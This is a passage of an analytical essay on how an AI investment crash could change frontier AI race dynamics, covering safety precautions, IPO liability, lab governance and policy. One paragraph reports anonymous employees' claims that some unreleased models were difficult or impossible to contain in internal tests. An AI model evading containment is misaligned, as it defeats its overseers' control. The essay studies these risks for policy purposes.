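The race becomes much safer when two of five developers drop out, but fear of bankruptcy among the remaining three more than cancels the gain. The percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration, so only their order is informative. Having fewer teams can also make the race less safe if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

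### Fewer rivals and slower scaling

Some developers left the race even while AI shares were rising. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, less than a year after Inflection raised $1.3 billion. Amazon and Google soon made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. A severe fall would probably lead to more such deals, and most of the people and chips would go to the large cloud companies. But a merger reduces the number of competitors only if both companies were developing frontier AI. SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not reduce it, because SpaceX had no frontier AI developer before.

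A fall would also make it cheaper to start a new developer, since rents for idle chips could drop sharply and anyone can build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download. These newcomers would probably stay some distance behind the frontier, because training a leading model would still cost billions. The race would then have fewer developers at the frontier and more behind it.

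Slower growth in compute would give everyone more time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In its scenario, three labs race through this period in 18 months, with half their compute going to research and total compute doubling every six months. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%.

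In Gan's equations, if compute stopped growing at the start of the period and the labs changed nothing else, the period would last about 32 months. If the labs also moved half of their research compute to paying customers, it would last about 45 months. A company that needs revenue may therefore slow its own research, which weakens the case that a shortage of money speeds up the race.

The extra months help only if safety research continues. Gan assumes that half of safety learning comes from dedicated compute and half from ordinary work. On that assumption, labs that cut all the dedicated compute would learn less about safety in 32 months than they otherwise would in 18.

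The cause of a fall in prices would matter as much as its size. If investors sold because AI systems had stopped improving, the race would be less dangerous anyway. If they sold because interest rates rose or customers adopted AI slowly, the models could keep improving while the companies ran short of money.

### What companies do when money is short

Evidence from other industries supports the more worrying path. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that workplace injuries rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow. Both studies are about routine safety, which managers can measure. A developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is much harder to measure, so it would be easier to neglect.

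Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behavior in a race more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned tests did not find the expected effects. Players took about as many risks at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

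Later analysis found that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe move were about 80% higher after the opponent had chosen it. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support, because the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, the effect of the opponent's choice suggests that one desperate company could make healthier rivals less careful.

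Caution may already be expensive for frontier developers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), Mills (2026) reported that many employees at both companies doubt anyone can safely release the companies' strongest models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and debates about whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first. The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many of their colleagues share these views.

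OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A fall in valuations would test both positions, since a company can't sell a model it withholds.

Anthropic could afford a delay. If holding back a model for 90 days cost it a whole quarter of growth at the recent 45% rate, it would lose about $7.7 billion of revenue, equal to 3% of its cash.

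Some of Anthropic's other funding is less secure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. The amount at risk may now be smaller, because *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's share purchase in November halved the financing Anthropic could still request from it, to $10 billion. OpenAI would find it harder to delay a release because its revenue is flat and its funding round is unfilled. If it still held back a strong model, that would be good evidence against the idea that companies short of money rush their releases.

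### Chinese developers and government money

A fall in American share prices would affect some developers more than others. Zhipu and MiniMax raise money in Hong Kong, a hedge fund backs DeepSeek, and Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. American and Chinese shares sometimes move in opposite directions. On January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, while Chinese technology shares rose over the following weeks. In a general panic, though, Hong Kong shares would probably fall too.

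If American developers slowed and Chinese ones did not, the American lead would shrink. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's skill is known and e = 0.5, a leader whose lead narrows from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts its precautions from 0.8 to 0.4. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), wondered whether competition from open Chinese models with few restrictions would make Anthropic and OpenAI rethink their guardrails. But Chinese developers depend on scarce advanced chips as well as money, and some train their models on the outputs of American ones, so slower American progress could slow them too.

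Open models may also make the race safer. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. Actual open releases come late and leave a lot out, so they provide much less of this benefit.

Governments might replace some of the lost private money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) examines such a crash from a public policy perspective. Ramzanali thinks the current growth in AI investment is unsustainable, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for chip financing in November 2025, the White House's AI adviser quickly ruled out a bailout. Officials might reconsider if a rescue seemed necessary to stay ahead of China.

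Such support would probably keep more developers in the race, but the government could attach conditions. When it rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and demanded a new business plan. It could also require a developer to let outsiders test its models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, and restraint by a single lab achieves far less than a rule that binds every lab.

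### How a stock-market listing affects release decisions

Investors in a listed company see its revenue every quarter. A survey of 401 financial executives, published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, found that to meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending in areas like research and 55% would delay a new project. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before each launch, finance chiefs calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, so that the board knows whether the company could afford to stop.

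Rivals also learn more about each other from quarterly reports. The table above suggests that this could make a race riskier, although revenue is a poor guide to how good an unreleased model is.

American law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its IPO filing even if nobody intended to mislead. Buyers can claim at most the difference between the offer price and the share's later value, so the potential liability grows as the price falls. A 30% fall from Anthropic's December 4 price would leave the shares near $88, above the $83 offer price. After a 70% fall to $38, claims on all 1,127 million shares could reach $51 billion in theory. For SpaceX, which already trades below its offer price, the maximum would be about $27 billion after a 30% fall.

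Actual claims would be much smaller, because buyers must show that their shares came from the offering, and the company can argue that something else caused the loss. The risk of such claims encourages companies to be truthful about safety, but also to be vague. Sharma notes that Anthropic's filing says its assessments "may lead" it to delay or withhold a model, wording that would be very hard to violate.

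The companies also differ in who can resist shareholders.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Main control | Founders have 50.1% of general votes, and an independent trust elects some directors | Elon Musk | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| Decisions about releases | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Management | Management, but a Foundation committee can stop a release |

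Anthropic's trust is weaker than its nominal board majority suggests. Ortutay reports that it elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must agree. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a race, the excuse a company is most likely to use for going ahead is that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. According to Sharma, when Anthropic relies mainly on that argument, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

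Outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At December prices, a stake that large would probably be worth more than $100 billion. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit, but the public cannot.

Founders with majority control can ignore a bad quarter, but this protects caution only if they want to be cautious. Musk, who can also ignore one, dropped xAI's public-benefit status in 2024. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone, which seems to conflict with its statement to Axios.

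OpenAI's rules are stricter for decisions on safety and security. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required its directors to consider only its mission in these decisions, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI has not published the terms on which it would list, so investors don't yet know how its filing will describe this duty.

### Would a crash make AI safer?

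Some people who want strict limits on AI would welcome a crash. They expect executives to lose political influence as funding dries up and the press turns against them, which would create a brief chance to pass enforceable rules. Few of them think a crash alone would be enough, because companies would go on adopting AI and could build more cheaply. Others fear that people would dismiss AI risk as part of the hype, and that safety organizations would lose donors when they most needed support. Insiders quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) think it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety even without a crash.

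A crash might also make it easier for developers to agree on a common limit, because companies that can't afford to speed up lose little by promising not to. Sam Altman has already praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Companies with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet, would be the obstacle because they would have the best chance of pulling ahead.

People who would welcome a crash have some historical support. The Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0 in July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt. But Congress wrote that law to stop the kind of false accounting that had cost investors money. The most obvious victims of an AI crash would be shareholders and lenders, so a new law might address data-center debt and not the testing of models.
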